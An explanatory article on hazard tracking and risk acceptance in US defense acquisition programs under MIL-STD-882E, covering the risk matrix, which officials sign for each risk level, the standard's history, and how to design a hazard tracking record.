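# Hazard Tracking and Residual Risk Acceptance in US Defense Programs

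## What is tracked, what is accepted, and by whom

US defense acquisition programs develop, buy and maintain equipment for the Department of Defense (which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025). Each program's staff record every known hazard, meaning any way their system could hurt people or damage equipment or the environment. They track each hazard until they have eliminated it or an official of sufficient rank has formally accepted the remaining risk, known as residual risk. Hazard tracking and risk acceptance are both part of system safety, an engineering discipline that aims for acceptable risk within the limits of cost, time and military usefulness.

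Before 2007, crews drove tactical vehicles in combat while programs were still modifying those vehicles to reduce a High risk of rollover. *ESOH Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (Forbes, 2014), an Air Force headquarters briefing, counts this among the cases where people died before senior managers were required to review the risk. For such a hazard, a properly kept record should show the state of the fix and, if the fix is not in place, the name of the official who accepted the risk.

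### Hazards, mishaps and the risk matrix

The working vocabulary comes from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a military standard that practitioners know as MIL-STD-882E, or just 882E. A hazard, in its terms, is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. A mishap is an event or series of events that unintentionally causes death, injury, occupational illness, damage to equipment or property, or damage to the environment. With the vehicle, the instability is the hazard and the crash is the mishap. Whatever sets the crash off, say a road edge that gives way, is a causal factor. It pays to keep these apart when writing an entry, because engineers can redesign an unstable vehicle and can do nothing to a crash that has not happened yet. (The standard also counts environmental harm from planned events as a mishap, which stretches the word a little.)

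Risk combines judgments of how severe the mishap would be and how likely it is. Severity has four categories, and a single qualifying consequence is enough to place a hazard in one.

- Category 1, Catastrophic: a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more.
- Category 2, Critical: a permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital, reversible significant environmental damage, or a loss from $1 million up to $10 million.
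- Category 3, Marginal: an injury or illness that costs at least one day of work, reversible moderate environmental damage, or a loss from $100,000 up to $1 million.
- Category 4, Negligible: anything smaller.

Probability levels run from A to F. The severity number and probability letter together form a risk assessment code, such as 1D. The matrix converts each code into one of four risk levels: High, Serious, Medium or Low.

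| Probability of the mishap in the life of one item | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Marginal (3) | Negligible (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A): likely to occur often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (B): will occur several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (C): likely to occur sometime | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (D): unlikely, but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
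| Improbable (E): so unlikely that one can assume it will not occur | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Eliminated (F): cannot occur | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

A Catastrophic hazard is rated High at code 1C, Serious at 1D and Medium at 1E. The possible death is the same in all three cases, and only the estimated likelihood differs. The standard prefers real frequency data for that estimate and puts Improbable at generally less than one in a million, but a program without such data may rely on the verbal definitions alone. An engineer with a new vehicle and few miles on it may therefore have to choose between "likely to occur sometime" (1C) and "unlikely, but possible" (1D), and that choice also determines how senior an official must decide whether to accept the risk.

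A Remote mishap is unlikely for any one vehicle, but across a fleet it "can reasonably be expected to occur". Whoever accepts a 1D risk for a fleet should expect a death or a comparable loss at some point.

In the matrix, a Catastrophic hazard never drops below Medium unless the program eliminates it. Level F is only for eliminated hazards, so training, warnings and protective equipment cannot move a hazard there.

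Programs may adjust the definitions or the matrix only with formal approval under their own service's policy. According to Forbes, an Air Force program office may add numbers to the probability levels but may not change the severity categories. Forbes argues that nobody could credibly ask the top acquisition official to accept a High risk that involved no loss of life, no loss above $10 million and no irreversible environmental damage. This argument fits the Catastrophic column well enough, but the standard matrix also rates some Critical hazards (2A and 2B) as High.

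882E defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without additional mitigation. The matrix does not mark any risk as tolerable or intolerable. A High risk becomes acceptable when that authority accepts it, and even a Low risk needs acceptance. If the authority refuses, the program has to reduce the risk further before it goes ahead.

### Initial, target and event risk

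A hazard usually has several risk assessments because the system changes as people work on it. Initial risk is the first assessment, which stays in the record as a fixed baseline. Target risk is the level the program manager plans to reach through mitigation measures, the standard's term for actions that remove a hazard or reduce its risk. Event risk is the hazard's risk for a particular hardware and software configuration during a particular event, such as a developmental test, a demonstration or fielding to operational units.

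Suppose engineers first assess the rollover hazard at 1C. They design a new suspension that should bring it to 1E, but the suspension is a year away, and the program wants to start road tests now with a speed governor on the old vehicle. The engineers judge that the governor brings the risk to 1D. The initial risk is 1C (High), the target risk is 1E (Medium), and the event risk for the road tests is 1D (Serious). An official has to accept the Serious risk before the tests begin, because the planned suspension won't yet protect the test drivers. When the program later fields the vehicle, it needs a new risk assessment and acceptance for the configuration it delivers. Forbes also uses "current risk" for the level at a given moment, a useful term that 882E does not define.

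882E also does not define "residual risk", although the previous edition used the phrase often. The Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), or MIL-STD-882D, required programs to track "residual mishap risk" and to have the appropriate authority accept it. The term meant the risk that remained after a program had carried out or exhausted all its mitigation techniques.

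Forbes explains that under the older approach, acceptance typically came just before or just after fielding. By then, people had already been exposed to the hazard without management's approval, and senior officials had few options other than to accept the risk. A March 2007 policy memorandum moved the decision to before any exposure. People still correctly use "residual risk" to mean the risk that remains once the chosen mitigation measures are in place. But a program that waits for its residual risk to settle before seeking acceptance has waited too long if tests are already under way.

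### The eight elements of the process

The 2012 standard divides the work into eight elements. They normally run in this order, though a team may go back over earlier steps.

1. Document the system safety approach: the program manager and the contractor write down how they will manage hazards and how officials will accept risks.
2. Identify and document hazards: analysts examine hardware, software, interfaces and intended use, along with mishap data and lessons from similar systems.
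3. Assess and document risk: they give each hazard a severity category and a probability level.
4. Identify and document risk mitigation measures: they estimate what each possible measure would achieve, preferring designs that remove the hazard to warnings and training.
5. Reduce risk: the program selects measures and puts them in place.
6. Verify, validate and document risk reduction: engineers confirm by analysis, test, demonstration or inspection that the measures exist and that they work.
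7. Accept risk and document: the appropriate authority accepts the risk before anyone or anything meets the hazard.
8. Manage life-cycle risk: after fielding, the program office keeps looking for new hazards and for changes in old ones.

Gill (2012) compared the 2000 and 2012 editions of the standard in a conference briefing, *MIL-STD-882E*, and judged that the newer text was more detailed but the fundamentals of the process were unchanged. The 2000 edition made tracking the eighth and last element, while the 2012 edition calls for a "closed-loop" hazard tracking system in the first. In such a system, a hazard stays in the record until someone has verified the fix and the right official has accepted any remaining risk, and new data can reopen an entry.

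### The officials

The contractor is the company that develops or builds the system under a government contract. In 882E, the word also covers government-run organizations that do the same work. Contractor engineers cannot accept a hazard's risk on the government's behalf, even if they know the hazard better than anyone else.

The program manager is the government official responsible for developing, producing and sustaining the system. The program manager is also accountable for credible reporting on cost, schedule and performance, and so faces pressure to deliver as well as a duty to deal with hazards. A lead systems engineer, who works for the program manager, runs the safety engineering and documents risk acceptances.

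A program executive officer oversees several program managers. The Department of Defense's *Operation of the Adaptive Acquisition Framework* (2020) makes that officer responsible for balancing risk, cost, schedule and performance across a portfolio of programs. The component acquisition executive ranks higher, as the top acquisition official of a component (a military department or defense agency).

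The user representative is not part of this chain. For a test, it is the command or agency responsible for the people, equipment and environment that the test exposes to the risk. For fielding, it is a command or agency that the department has formally designated to represent users in its requirements process. In both cases, the representative must be at a level equivalent to that of the official who accepts the risk. Forbes explains that the role gives users a way to block a risk they find unacceptable, because operators and maintainers, unlike acquisition officials, will have to live with the hazard.

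The Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020) requires an official to accept the risk of a known hazard before a program exposes people, equipment or the environment to it. The component acquisition executive must accept a High risk, an official at program executive officer level a Serious risk, and the program manager a Medium or Low risk. The user representative must formally concur before a High or Serious risk is accepted. For the vehicle, the component acquisition executive would accept a 1C risk, the program executive officer a 1D risk, and the program manager a 1E risk.

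The title of program executive officer is going out of use. In November 2025, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced the reorganization of program executive offices into portfolio acquisition executives (Lopez, 2026, *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*). The U.S. Air Force had designated one for each of its 17 portfolios by July 4, 2026, according to its *Air Force delivers on acquisition transformation, redesignates executives as PAEs*. The U.S. Navy describes the new post as broader than the old one, with direct authority over technical, contracting and sustainment functions as well as program offices.

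The Department of War has not updated its rule on risk acceptance to reflect the move from program executive officers to portfolio acquisition executives. Its official list of instructions, *DoW Issuances*, shows no change to the 2020 engineering instruction. AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026) treats the two titles as synonyms within the Air Force's Modernization Process Model until policy changes. It seems sensible to read the safety rule the same way, since it calls for an official at "program executive officer-level" and the new executives hold that place in the chain. But this is an inference, because AFACPO's notice covers the process model and not the engineering instruction. A program with a Serious risk to accept should therefore get its service's written position on who signs.

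### Safety risk and program risk

Defense programs also manage risks to cost, schedule and performance, usually under the name of program risks. The two kinds meet in the same reviews and share some of the same words, which makes them easy to confuse. What people must do about them differs. Managers report program risks at program reviews, in Forbes's summary, whereas an official must formally accept a safety risk. (Defense documents often file safety risks under ESOH, for environment, safety and occupational health.)

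The scales also differ. The 2006 program-risk guide that Forbes cites uses a five-by-five matrix with only three levels, High, Medium and Low, and no Serious level. A "High" on a program manager's risk chart may therefore mean a late delivery, and it doesn't by itself determine who must sign for a hazard. The Air Force requires its program offices to use a fixed translation matrix when they show safety risks on the program chart.

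A hazard can also be a program risk. If the new suspension costs more than planned or delays production, the rollover hazard threatens the budget and schedule as well as the crew. Forbes advises tracking and reporting such a risk with the program risks but managing it as a safety risk. A manager can resolve a schedule problem by moving a date, but that doesn't make the vehicle any less likely to roll over.

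The acceptance rule covers risk from the equipment itself, such as a vehicle's tendency to roll over. Operational risk, the danger that comes with a given mission or combat action, is outside the process. A commander responsible for an event can always assume that risk if the mission is critical enough to go ahead.

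## Where the rule came from and which documents bind a program now

Closed-loop hazard tracking and the requirement for a more senior signature as risk rises are both older than the 2012 edition of MIL-STD-882 (882E), which is often credited with them. The term "closed-loop" goes back to the 1977 edition, and the U.S. Army had three tiers of risk acceptance by 1990. Acquisition policy names the officials who accept risk, and 882E refers readers to that policy.

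### Hazard tracking, 1969 to 2000

The first edition of MIL-STD-882, the Department of Defense's *System safety program for systems and associated subsystems and equipment, requirements for* (1969), was 18 pages long. According to Smith's *Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882* (2008), it was the department's first system safety standard and made a safety program mandatory for everything the department bought. Its stated purpose was to set requirements for these programs and guide contractors in writing their safety plans. The second edition added probability levels.

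That second edition, the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), required hazard analyses and reports to provide "closed-loop procedures to ensure timely resolution of all identified hazards".

The U.S. Army's *AR 385-16 System Safety Engineering and Management* (1990) went further. It required program managers to record every identified hazard, and the status of its fix, in a hazard tracking system and to keep that record until the Army disposed of the equipment. Managers could choose their own paperwork for low risks but still had to track them.

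The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993), known as 882C, made hazard tracking a numbered task. Under Task 106, the contractor set up a "single closed-loop hazard tracking system" and kept a hazard log. Each entry described the hazard and its risk, the recommended controls and their status, the people responsible, any residual risk, and the steps from discovering the hazard to bringing its risk to an acceptable level. The "managing activity", usually the government office buying the system, closed the entry by signing it.

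Task 106 was optional, though, and the 1993 edition's sample task list for small or low-risk programs left it out. One of the edition's example matrices also suggested that hazards coded 1E, 2E, 3D or 3E might not need tracking. A program following that example could have dropped an improbable but fatal hazard from its log, which the Army's regulation did not allow.

In 2000 the Department of Defense issued a new edition of the standard, 882D, which dropped the numbered tasks but made tracking mandatory. Section 4 required every program to track hazards, their closure actions and the residual risk throughout the system's life, and to keep the user informed.

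### Graded acceptance, 1977 to 2005

The early editions provided for risk acceptance but did not assign it to a hierarchy of officials. The 1977 edition required a contractor who could not eliminate or adequately control a Catastrophic or Critical hazard to present alternatives to the managing activity immediately. The goal in the 1984 edition was likewise to reduce risk to a level acceptable to the managing activity.

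The Army's 1990 regulation, which took effect on June 4, sorted risks into three tiers and assigned them within the chain of Army acquisition executive, program executive officer and program manager. A program manager who needed a different arrangement had to submit a matrix for approval. The regulation replaced a 1985 edition, so some form of the tiers may be older.

Three years later the three tiers appeared in the military standard, but only as an example in an appendix. The example assigned High risks to the service acquisition executive, Medium risks to the program executive officer and Low risks to the program manager. It had no Serious level, and it was stricter than today's matrix about hazards that could kill but were unlikely to. A vehicle rollover hazard coded 1D would have gone to the service acquisition executive, whereas a program executive officer accepts it today. If coded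 1E, it would have gone to the program executive officer, but today the program manager can accept it.

The same appendix warned program managers to watch their contractors, because engineering changes were "major profit centers" and the hardest ones to refuse were those labeled "Safety". A contractor could therefore profit from a hazard it had let into the design. The appendix advised program managers to make sure risks were accepted at the proper level of authority, and to justify the higher risks to the decision makers rather than to the safety community.

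Forbes (2005), in *Using MIL-STD-882D to Integrate ESOH into SE*, traces the binding department-wide rule to DoD 5000.2-R, a 1996 acquisition regulation that required programs to identify, assess, mitigate and accept hazard risks. The regulation cited no safety standard, and the department at the time would not let programs put MIL-STD-882C on contract because it considered the standard too prescriptive. So for about four years, programs had to accept risks formally but had no current military standard they could impose on a contractor.

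The 2000 edition filled that gap. It left the choice of official to DoD 5000.2-R, and its example table assigned High risks to the component acquisition executive, Serious risks to the program executive officer, Medium risks to the program manager and Low risks to whomever the program directed. The example matrix of 2000 gives the same risk level as the 2012 matrix for every combination of severity category and probability from A to E.

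Forbes shows that under DoDI 5000.2, a new instruction in May 2003, the program manager accepted both Medium and Low risks, as in the current tiers. The three-tier rule was therefore in force across the department by 2003. It probably dates from 1996, since Forbes describes the instruction as carrying over the requirements of that year.

Users gained a formal say in risk acceptance more slowly. On the Army's 1990 form, the user representative made a recommendation on each risk before the acquisition manager decided. The 2000 standard required the acceptance authority to include the system user in the risk review, but did not require the user's consent. In October 2005 Forbes wrote that the role of operational commands in accepting risk needed "greater definition" and should not be left to the acquisition community alone. By May 2012, 882E required the user representative's formal concurrence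 for Serious and High risks. The requirement therefore appeared between those two dates, and may have come from the March 2007 memorandum that required risks to be accepted before exposure to the hazard.

### What the 2012 edition changed

As late as October 2005, Forbes opposed returning to a prescriptive standard, arguing that it drove up costs and limited flexibility. But by 2008 a revision was under way that would restore the numbered tasks. Smith lists among the first reasons for the revision changes in acquisition policy and the desire of government and industry to have the tasks readily available to cite in contracts. That year the drafters planned a modest update called "882D, Revision 1" and expected to finish by mid-2009.

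The department didn't publish MIL-STD-882E until May 11, 2012, because the standard was extensively rewritten and every change needed unanimous agreement, according to a timeline in a National Defense Industrial Association briefing. The Pentagon's systems engineering office prompted the rewrite by setting new objectives in January 2011. Each service had one vote, and the voting representatives went through the draft paragraph by paragraph. They then applied the same unanimity rule to comments from industry and government.

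The new edition also raised the monetary thresholds for severity. The 2000 edition's suggested categories classed a loss above $1 million as Catastrophic, but the threshold is now $10 million. A hazard whose only consequence is a $2 million loss would therefore move from Catastrophic to Critical, and its risk level may also drop. An engineer who inherits an old log should check which edition the program used to assign its codes before relying on them.

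### The documents in force

Four kinds of document now bind a program, and they bind different people. The engineering instruction of 2020 carries the number DoDI 5000.88.

| Document | Whom it binds | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| DoDI 5000.88 (November 2020) | The military departments and agencies, including their program managers and lead systems engineers | Who accepts each level of risk, by when, and with whose concurrence |
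| MIL-STD-882E with Change 1 (September 2023) | Program staff, because DoDI 5000.88 requires them to use its method; contractors, when their contract cites it | Definitions, the eight elements and the risk matrix |
| Service and command rules | The programs and sites of that service or command | Local procedures, forms and approvals |
| The contract | The contractor | The tasks to perform and the data to deliver |

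DoDI 5000.88 also determines which documents a reviewer can check for evidence. It requires a program to set out its system safety strategy in its systems engineering plan. A program on the main route for major purchases must also maintain a Programmatic Environment, Safety, and Occupational Health Evaluation (PESHE), which lists identified risks and their current status. Other programs may tailor the PESHE to their schedule and needs.

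Change 1 is the only amendment to 882E so far. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, explains that its main purpose was to make system safety cover civilian harm. A 2022 action plan had directed the department to consider weapon features that protect civilians, such as a way to abort an attack after launch or to adjust a weapon's explosive yield. Change 1 defined civilian harm and listed civilian harm requirements among those a program must identify and pass on to its subcontractors.

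Two smaller edits in Change 1 matter more for risk acceptance. One rewrote the opening paragraph of Section 4 in contractually binding language, and the other corrected the reference to the policy that names the officials who can accept risk. EverySpec's *MIL-STD-882 Rev. E* reproduces the 2012 wording, which cites DoDI 5000.02 for the acceptance authorities. In November 2020 the department moved the systems engineering part of that instruction into DoDI 5000.88, so the standard cited the wrong document for almost three years. The new wording, quoted in AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, refers to the "applicable" instruction in the 5000 series, so it will remain correct if the department moves the rule again. Copies of the 2012 text are still in circulation, and a safety engineer should check that the program's copy includes the change.

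Service and command rules add local detail. The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a supplement for its Arnold Engineering Development Complex, directs staff to prepare a particular hazard analysis instead of a system safety risk assessment. An engineer who brought a test there with only the usual risk assessment would have the wrong document, even if the assessment were correct.

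### When a contract names no task

If a contract requires compliance with MIL-STD-882E but names no specific tasks, only Sections 3 and 4 of the standard are mandatory. Section 3 contains the definitions and Section 4 the eight elements, so the contractor must identify hazards, assess them, reduce the risk and track the results. The numbered tasks, which cover particular analyses, plans and reports, do not apply.

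Buyers choose among the tasks because each one costs money and few programs need them all. The 1993 edition already directed buyers to cite both the standard and each task number, and to add the details the contractor would need to do the work. A buyer who skips this step has not ordered the work, so the contractor has little reason to do it unpaid.

A contract that cited 882C alone required the contractor to perform 11 tasks in a tailored form, including quarterly progress reports and a log of every hazard initially ranked Catastrophic, Critical or Marginal. Since 2000, citing the standard alone has imposed only the core requirements. A program office that wants a particular kind of hazard analysis, or a regular progress report, must name the task in the contract.

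### When the texts conflict

If the text of 882E conflicts with a document it cites, 882E prevails unless the standard or the contract specifies otherwise. The standard does not override applicable laws and regulations without a specific exemption.

The standard defers to the 5000-series instructions on who signs for a risk, which leaves little room for dispute. A contract cannot change who signs, because it governs the contractor's work, while DoDI 5000.88 governs the government's staff. If a contract let the contractor's chief engineer close Medium risks, the program manager would still have to accept them.

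Two of the department's instructions, DoDI 5000.02 and DoDI 5000.88, are harder to reconcile. DoDI 5000.88, which is later and more specific, reserves acceptance of High and Serious risks for officials more senior than the program manager. Asiello (2023), in *A Hallmark of Mission Resilience*, summarizes DoDI 5000.02 as saying that the program manager, in consultation with the user representative, determines which risks the program must eliminate or mitigate and which "can be accepted". Read alone, this could suggest that the program manager may accept even a High risk. The sensible reading is that the program manager decides which risks to put forward for acceptance, and the official at the right level then accepts or refuses them.

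### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The department has reorganized faster than it has updated these documents. For instance, it has not reissued DoDI 5000.88 to reflect the move from program executive officers to portfolio acquisition executives.

The process for setting military requirements has also changed. Under 882E, the user representative for fielding is a command or agency designated through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), the process by which the Joint Staff and the services reviewed and approved requirements for new equipment. In August 2025 the department's leaders ordered the end of JCIDS. Change 1 is two years older than that order, so the definition in 882E still depends on JCIDS.

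Tests are not affected, because their user representatives do not depend on JCIDS. A program that already has a designated representative for fielding can keep that designation on file. A new program without one should ask its service to name the representative in writing, well before it needs concurrence on a High or Serious risk.

### The search for a successor to 882E

In 2021 the department set up a working group to decide whether to revise the standard, cancel it, or replace it with an industry standard, which federal policy favors where practical. Hales reports that the group identified 31 candidates and drew up ten essential elements that a replacement had to meet. These elements included criteria for hazard tracking, a requirement for formal risk acceptance, and wording that could bind a contractor.

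The group found only one candidate worth a full evaluation, GEIA-STD-0010 Rev A from the standards body SAE International, and rejected it in December 2022. The standard had no mandatory risk matrix and did not adequately cover hazard tracking or who may accept a risk. It also did not require approval before people were exposed to a hazard, so a program that relied on it alone could have kept good safety records and still let soldiers drive a vehicle before anyone had accepted the risk.

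The Defense Standardization Council, which oversees such decisions, then asked the group to find out whether standards bodies could write or adapt something suitable, and to list the weaknesses of 882E itself. Work on the list began in May 2023, and the group expected it to take two or three months. In October 2024, DeLuca and Vega (2024), of the Pentagon's research and engineering office, told a conference that the technical team had identified 62 gaps, ranked them by priority and proposed a broad correction for each. The voting members were working through them in six review meetings.

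The number of gaps alone is weak evidence against the standard, because DeLuca and Vega did not list them and their definition covers any difference between the current text and the outcome wanted from the next update. A missing topic and a clumsy sentence could each count as a gap.

At that point, the Air Force would draft a new edition, 882F, only if the working group recommended keeping and revising the standard and the council approved. It would draft 882F in increments and leave further changes for an 882G. No 882F has appeared. GlobalSpec's catalog entry *Standard Practice System Safety* lists Change 1 as the active and most current version, and the Air Force supplement of May 2026 still cites 882E.

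## Setting up the hazard tracking system

A hazard tracking system can be a spreadsheet or a purpose-built database, because MIL-STD-882E specifies what the record must contain but lets the program choose the tool. The program office and the contractor should agree on fields, access and data rights before anyone enters a hazard, because changing them later is slow. For example, an engineer who adds a configuration field in the third year has to work out which version of the vehicle each old entry described.

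### The eight required data elements

In paragraph 4.3.1 of the 2012 text, the Department of Defense sets eight elements as the minimum for any hazard tracking system.

1. Identified hazards: if an entry names only the crash, nobody can tell from it what to redesign.
2. Associated mishaps: what each hazard could lead to. The severity category has no basis without this.
3. Risk assessments (initial, target and event): with a single risk field, the first update erases the baseline, and a reader may mistake a planned improvement for one already on the vehicle.
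4. Identified mitigation measures: every option the engineers considered. An official deciding whether to accept a risk needs the rejected options too, to judge whether the program could have done more.
5. Selected mitigation measures: what the program has committed to do. Without this field, an idea from a meeting can pass for a decision.
6. Hazard status: how far the hazard has moved toward closure.
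7. Verification of risk reductions: without this evidence, a code of 1E may rest on nothing more than a drawing.
8. Risk acceptances: proof that an official with the authority to do so agreed to expose people to the risk.

Other paragraphs of Section 4 require the record to also include the expected risk reduction for each possible measure, software's contributions to risk, and a separate entry for each acceptance decision. If the program assigns numbers to the probability levels, it must document them, because otherwise a later reader cannot tell what rate of rollovers the letter D stood for.

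A hazard needs a description as well as a title. The conference briefing *MIL-STD-882E: Hazard Tracking System Requirements and Options* (Thacker, 2012) recommends describing the hazard's source, mechanism and outcome. One of its examples is a laceration (outcome) from unprotected skin exposure (mechanism) to a sharp edge (source). For the vehicle, an entry might read "death of a crew member from a rollover when a road edge gives way, due to a high center of gravity".

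### What Tasks 101 and 106 add

Two optional tasks contain longer lists. Task 101 covers the contractor's whole effort to identify and mitigate hazards, and Task 106 covers the tracking system. Both lists add the system and subsystem, the versions the entry applies to, references to requirements, the system mode, the causal factor, the effects, the person who must act, and a log of changes. Task 106 also adds any hazardous material data the government specifies.

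The version field, which the tasks call "applicability", ties an entry to particular hardware designs or software releases. If a program fields vehicles with both the old and the new suspension, a rollover entry without this field could make a commander think every vehicle has the lower risk.

System mode matters for a similar reason. A vehicle that is safe on the road may crush a mechanic when it is on a jack, and an entry that covers only driving would miss that hazard.

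The eight required elements do not include the name of the person responsible for the next step, but Task 106 calls for recording the action person and their part of the organization. If no one is named, an open hazard can pass through several reviews while each team assumes another is working on it. Recording the organization is also useful because the action person may change jobs.

The hazard management log records the original entry and every later change to it. If someone changes the rollover hazard from 1C to 1D the week before a test, the decision to accept the risk moves from the component acquisition executive to the program executive officer, and without a log nobody can see who made the change. The British Ministry of Defence expects its hazard logs to show what decisions people made, when and why. Task 106 does not require the reason for a change, but a program should record it.

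Task 106 is also more exact about how to record risk acceptance. The record must give the title and organization of the official who accepted the risk and, where applicable, of the user representative who concurred, along with the date and the location of the signed document. Task 106 does not require the official's name, but it is worth recording because, if the signed document is lost, the title and organization would identify only the office and not the person who accepted the risk.

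The two tasks call for the verification method, while Section 4 calls for verification that the risk was reduced. A record needs both, because "road test" in the method field shows how engineers planned to check the governor but not whether the governor worked.

In a second briefing, *MIL-STD-882E: Contracting* (2013), Thacker warns safety staff that they will have to justify the price of each optional task. They can ask bidders to price the tasks separately, then choose among them once the prices are in. Thacker suggests Task 106 for programs that doubt the contractor's ability or want the tracking done in a particular way.

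### A blank record

The form below combines the required elements with those of the two tasks. Rows and details marked "extra" are not in either list. Some of them, such as the hazard number, current risk and completion date, come from a fuller field list in Thacker's 2012 briefing.

| Field | What to enter | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard number | A unique number that nobody reuses | Extra |
| System and subsystem | Vehicle, then suspension, brakes and so on | Tasks 101 and 106 |
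| Applicability | Hardware designs and software releases that have the hazard | Tasks 101 and 106 |
| System mode | Operation, maintenance, test, storage, transport or disposal | Tasks 101 and 106 |
| Requirements references | Paragraphs of the specification that bear on the hazard | Tasks 101 and 106 |
| Hazard | The condition that could lead to a mishap | Section 4 |
| Causal factor | The hardware, software, human or environmental trigger | Tasks 101 and 106 |
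| Mishap | The unplanned event | Section 4 |
| Effects | The harm to people, equipment or the environment | Tasks 101 and 106 |
| Initial risk | Code, level and date; never overwrite | Section 4 |
| Target risk | Code, level and the measures it depends on; new line if the plan changes | Section 4 |
| Event risk | Event, configuration, code and level; one line per event | Section 4 |
| Current risk | Code and level today | Extra |
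| Identified mitigation measures | Each option and its expected risk reduction | Section 4 |
| Selected mitigation measures | Each chosen measure and the version that contains it; completion date (extra) | Section 4; Task 106 for the version |
| Verification and validation | Method, result, date and location of the evidence | Section 4 for the result; Tasks 101 and 106 for the method |
| Action person | Name and organization | Tasks 101 and 106 |
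| Hazard status | Current status; date of last change (extra) | Section 4 |
| Risk acceptance | Event, authority's title and organization, date, location of signed document; name (extra); one line per acceptance | Section 4; Task 106 for the details |
| User concurrence | The same details for the user representative | Task 106 |
| Hazardous material data | Whatever the government specifies | Task 106 |
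| Hazard management log | Date, author, old entry and new entry for every change; reason (extra) | Tasks 101 and 106 |

Thacker advises choosing a tool that can hold multiple event risks and acceptances for each hazard, as well as multiple target risks, since a budget cut or a disappointing test may change the plan. A spreadsheet with one row per hazard makes this difficult. If someone overwrites the acceptance for road tests with the acceptance for fielding, the program loses its evidence that anyone accepted the risk to the test drivers.

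### One database or two

MIL-STD-882E requires the contractor and the government to have access to the hazard tracking system. Under Task 106, the contractor sets it up and maintains it. After fielding, the program office must maintain the tracking system for the rest of the defense system's life. The simplest arrangement is a single database that both use from the start, with control passing to the program office at fielding.

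If the contractor and the program office keep separate databases, their records will come to differ. For example, the contractor's engineers might raise the event risk of the rollover hazard from 1D to 1C because of new test data, while the program office's database still shows 1D. The program executive officer could then sign for a risk that only the component acquisition executive may accept. The two sides may still want separate databases, because the contractor may not want its customer to read every preliminary concern, and the government may hold classified data that some of the contractor's staff cannot see.

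A program that must have two databases should use the same hazard numbers in both, decide which one governs, and compare them before every test and acceptance decision. Some programs may prefer a monthly file from the contractor, but that alone probably does not give the government the access that Section 4 requires, and the file's contents may be four weeks out of date by the end of the month. Task 102, an optional task for a system safety program plan, does allow delivery on paper, electronically or through real-time access.

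### Hazards from subcontractors

Task 101 requires the tracking system to include hazard data from subcontractors, vendors and suppliers. The main contractor has to tell them which analyses to perform, what risk and verification data to supply, and in what format. If it does so only after signing the subcontracts, it may have to pay extra for the data or retype it from reports that use different risk codes.

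A supplier often knows how its part can fail but not how the failure would affect the whole system. The maker of a suspension strut, for example, can report that the strut may collapse under a heavy load, but only the main contractor can determine whether the vehicle would then roll over. The tracking system should therefore list the strut's failure as a causal factor linked to the rollover hazard, and the main contractor's engineers should assess the risk for the vehicle. If the strut's failure is recorded separately with a low risk code, a reviewer may never connect it to a possible death.

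Off-the-shelf products and government-supplied equipment also bring hazards. Task 102 requires the contractor's plan to cover both, but the contractor may have no data on, for example, a radio it did not choose or buy. In that case, the program office has to get the hazard data from the office that manages the radio.

### Who may read, edit and change a status

882E specifies only "appropriate controls on data management", so each program has to write its own rules on editing rights. The *ESAMS Overview* (2014) describes a military workplace-safety database in which users can create, view or edit data at the level assigned to them. That database serves a different purpose, but similar access rules suit a hazard tracking system.

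A workable division of editing rights would let subcontractors draft entries for their own parts and let the main contractor's safety engineers edit the technical fields. They could also propose a new risk code or status, which the program office's safety staff would approve. Only government staff would enter risk acceptances, working from the signed document. User representatives need to read the entries that affect their people, because 882E includes these representatives in the process throughout the system's life.

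Programs can divide the work differently, but an engineer whose schedule depends on closing a hazard should not be able to close it or change its risk code alone.

The government also has to tell the contractor when it accepts a risk. Task 106 suggests that the contract describe how the government will communicate these decisions. Otherwise the contractor's engineers may keep treating an accepted risk as unaccepted or, more dangerously, assume that an official has accepted a risk when none has.

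### Configuration control and engineering changes

Configuration control is how a program approves design changes and tracks versions of the design. 882E requires procedures that keep risk management staff aware of changes, and suggests including those staff in configuration control. The government must also receive the configuration details and documents that support each risk acceptance, and keep them for the life of the system.

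Each hazard record should list the versions it covers, and each engineering change proposal (a formal request to alter the design) should list the hazards it affects. For example, if engineers verified the speed governor with software release 2.1 and a proposal for release 2.2 raises the speed limit, the proposal should cite the rollover hazard's number so that a safety engineer reviews it before approval. Without that reference, the hazard record will still show a verified governor and an accepted 1D risk for software that is no longer in the vehicle.

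A program can order this review from the contractor under Task 304, which covers engineering change proposals, deficiency reports, mishaps and requests for waivers.

### Rights in the data

Section 4 gives the government "government purpose rights" in all data recorded in the system, and in the studies, analyses, test data and notes that the contractor produces for it under the contract. Under defense procurement rules, the government can use such data freely within its own organizations and give it to another company for government purposes, including a competition for the next contract. It cannot authorize commercial use. Where the government has only "limited rights", it generally needs the first contractor's permission to share the data with a competitor for those purposes.

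Government purpose rights matter most when the contractor changes. If a second company wins the contract to maintain the vehicle, these rights let the program office hand over the whole record. Without them, the new engineers may receive little more than a list of hazards. They would not know that the governor's limit kept the rollover risk at 1D, and might raise the limit in response to drivers' complaints.

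The government needs a copy of the tracking data as well as rights to it. Task 102 requires the contractor to deliver the data both during the contract and when it closes. A program can also cite NPFC's *Hazard Tracking System (HTS) Data* (2016), a standard description of the data a contractor must deliver. It covers the elements in Section 4 and any that the chosen tasks add. Its catalog entry also lists a version dated February 2022, so a buyer should check which one to cite.

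The rights in Section 4 cover the data but not the software that holds it, so the contract should require an export that another tool can read, with the change log and the links between entries intact. A new contractor will also need the drawings and test reports cited in the record. The Missile Defense Agency's *Engineering Data Package* (2017) describes a delivery meant partly to let the government move hardware or software to another contractor.

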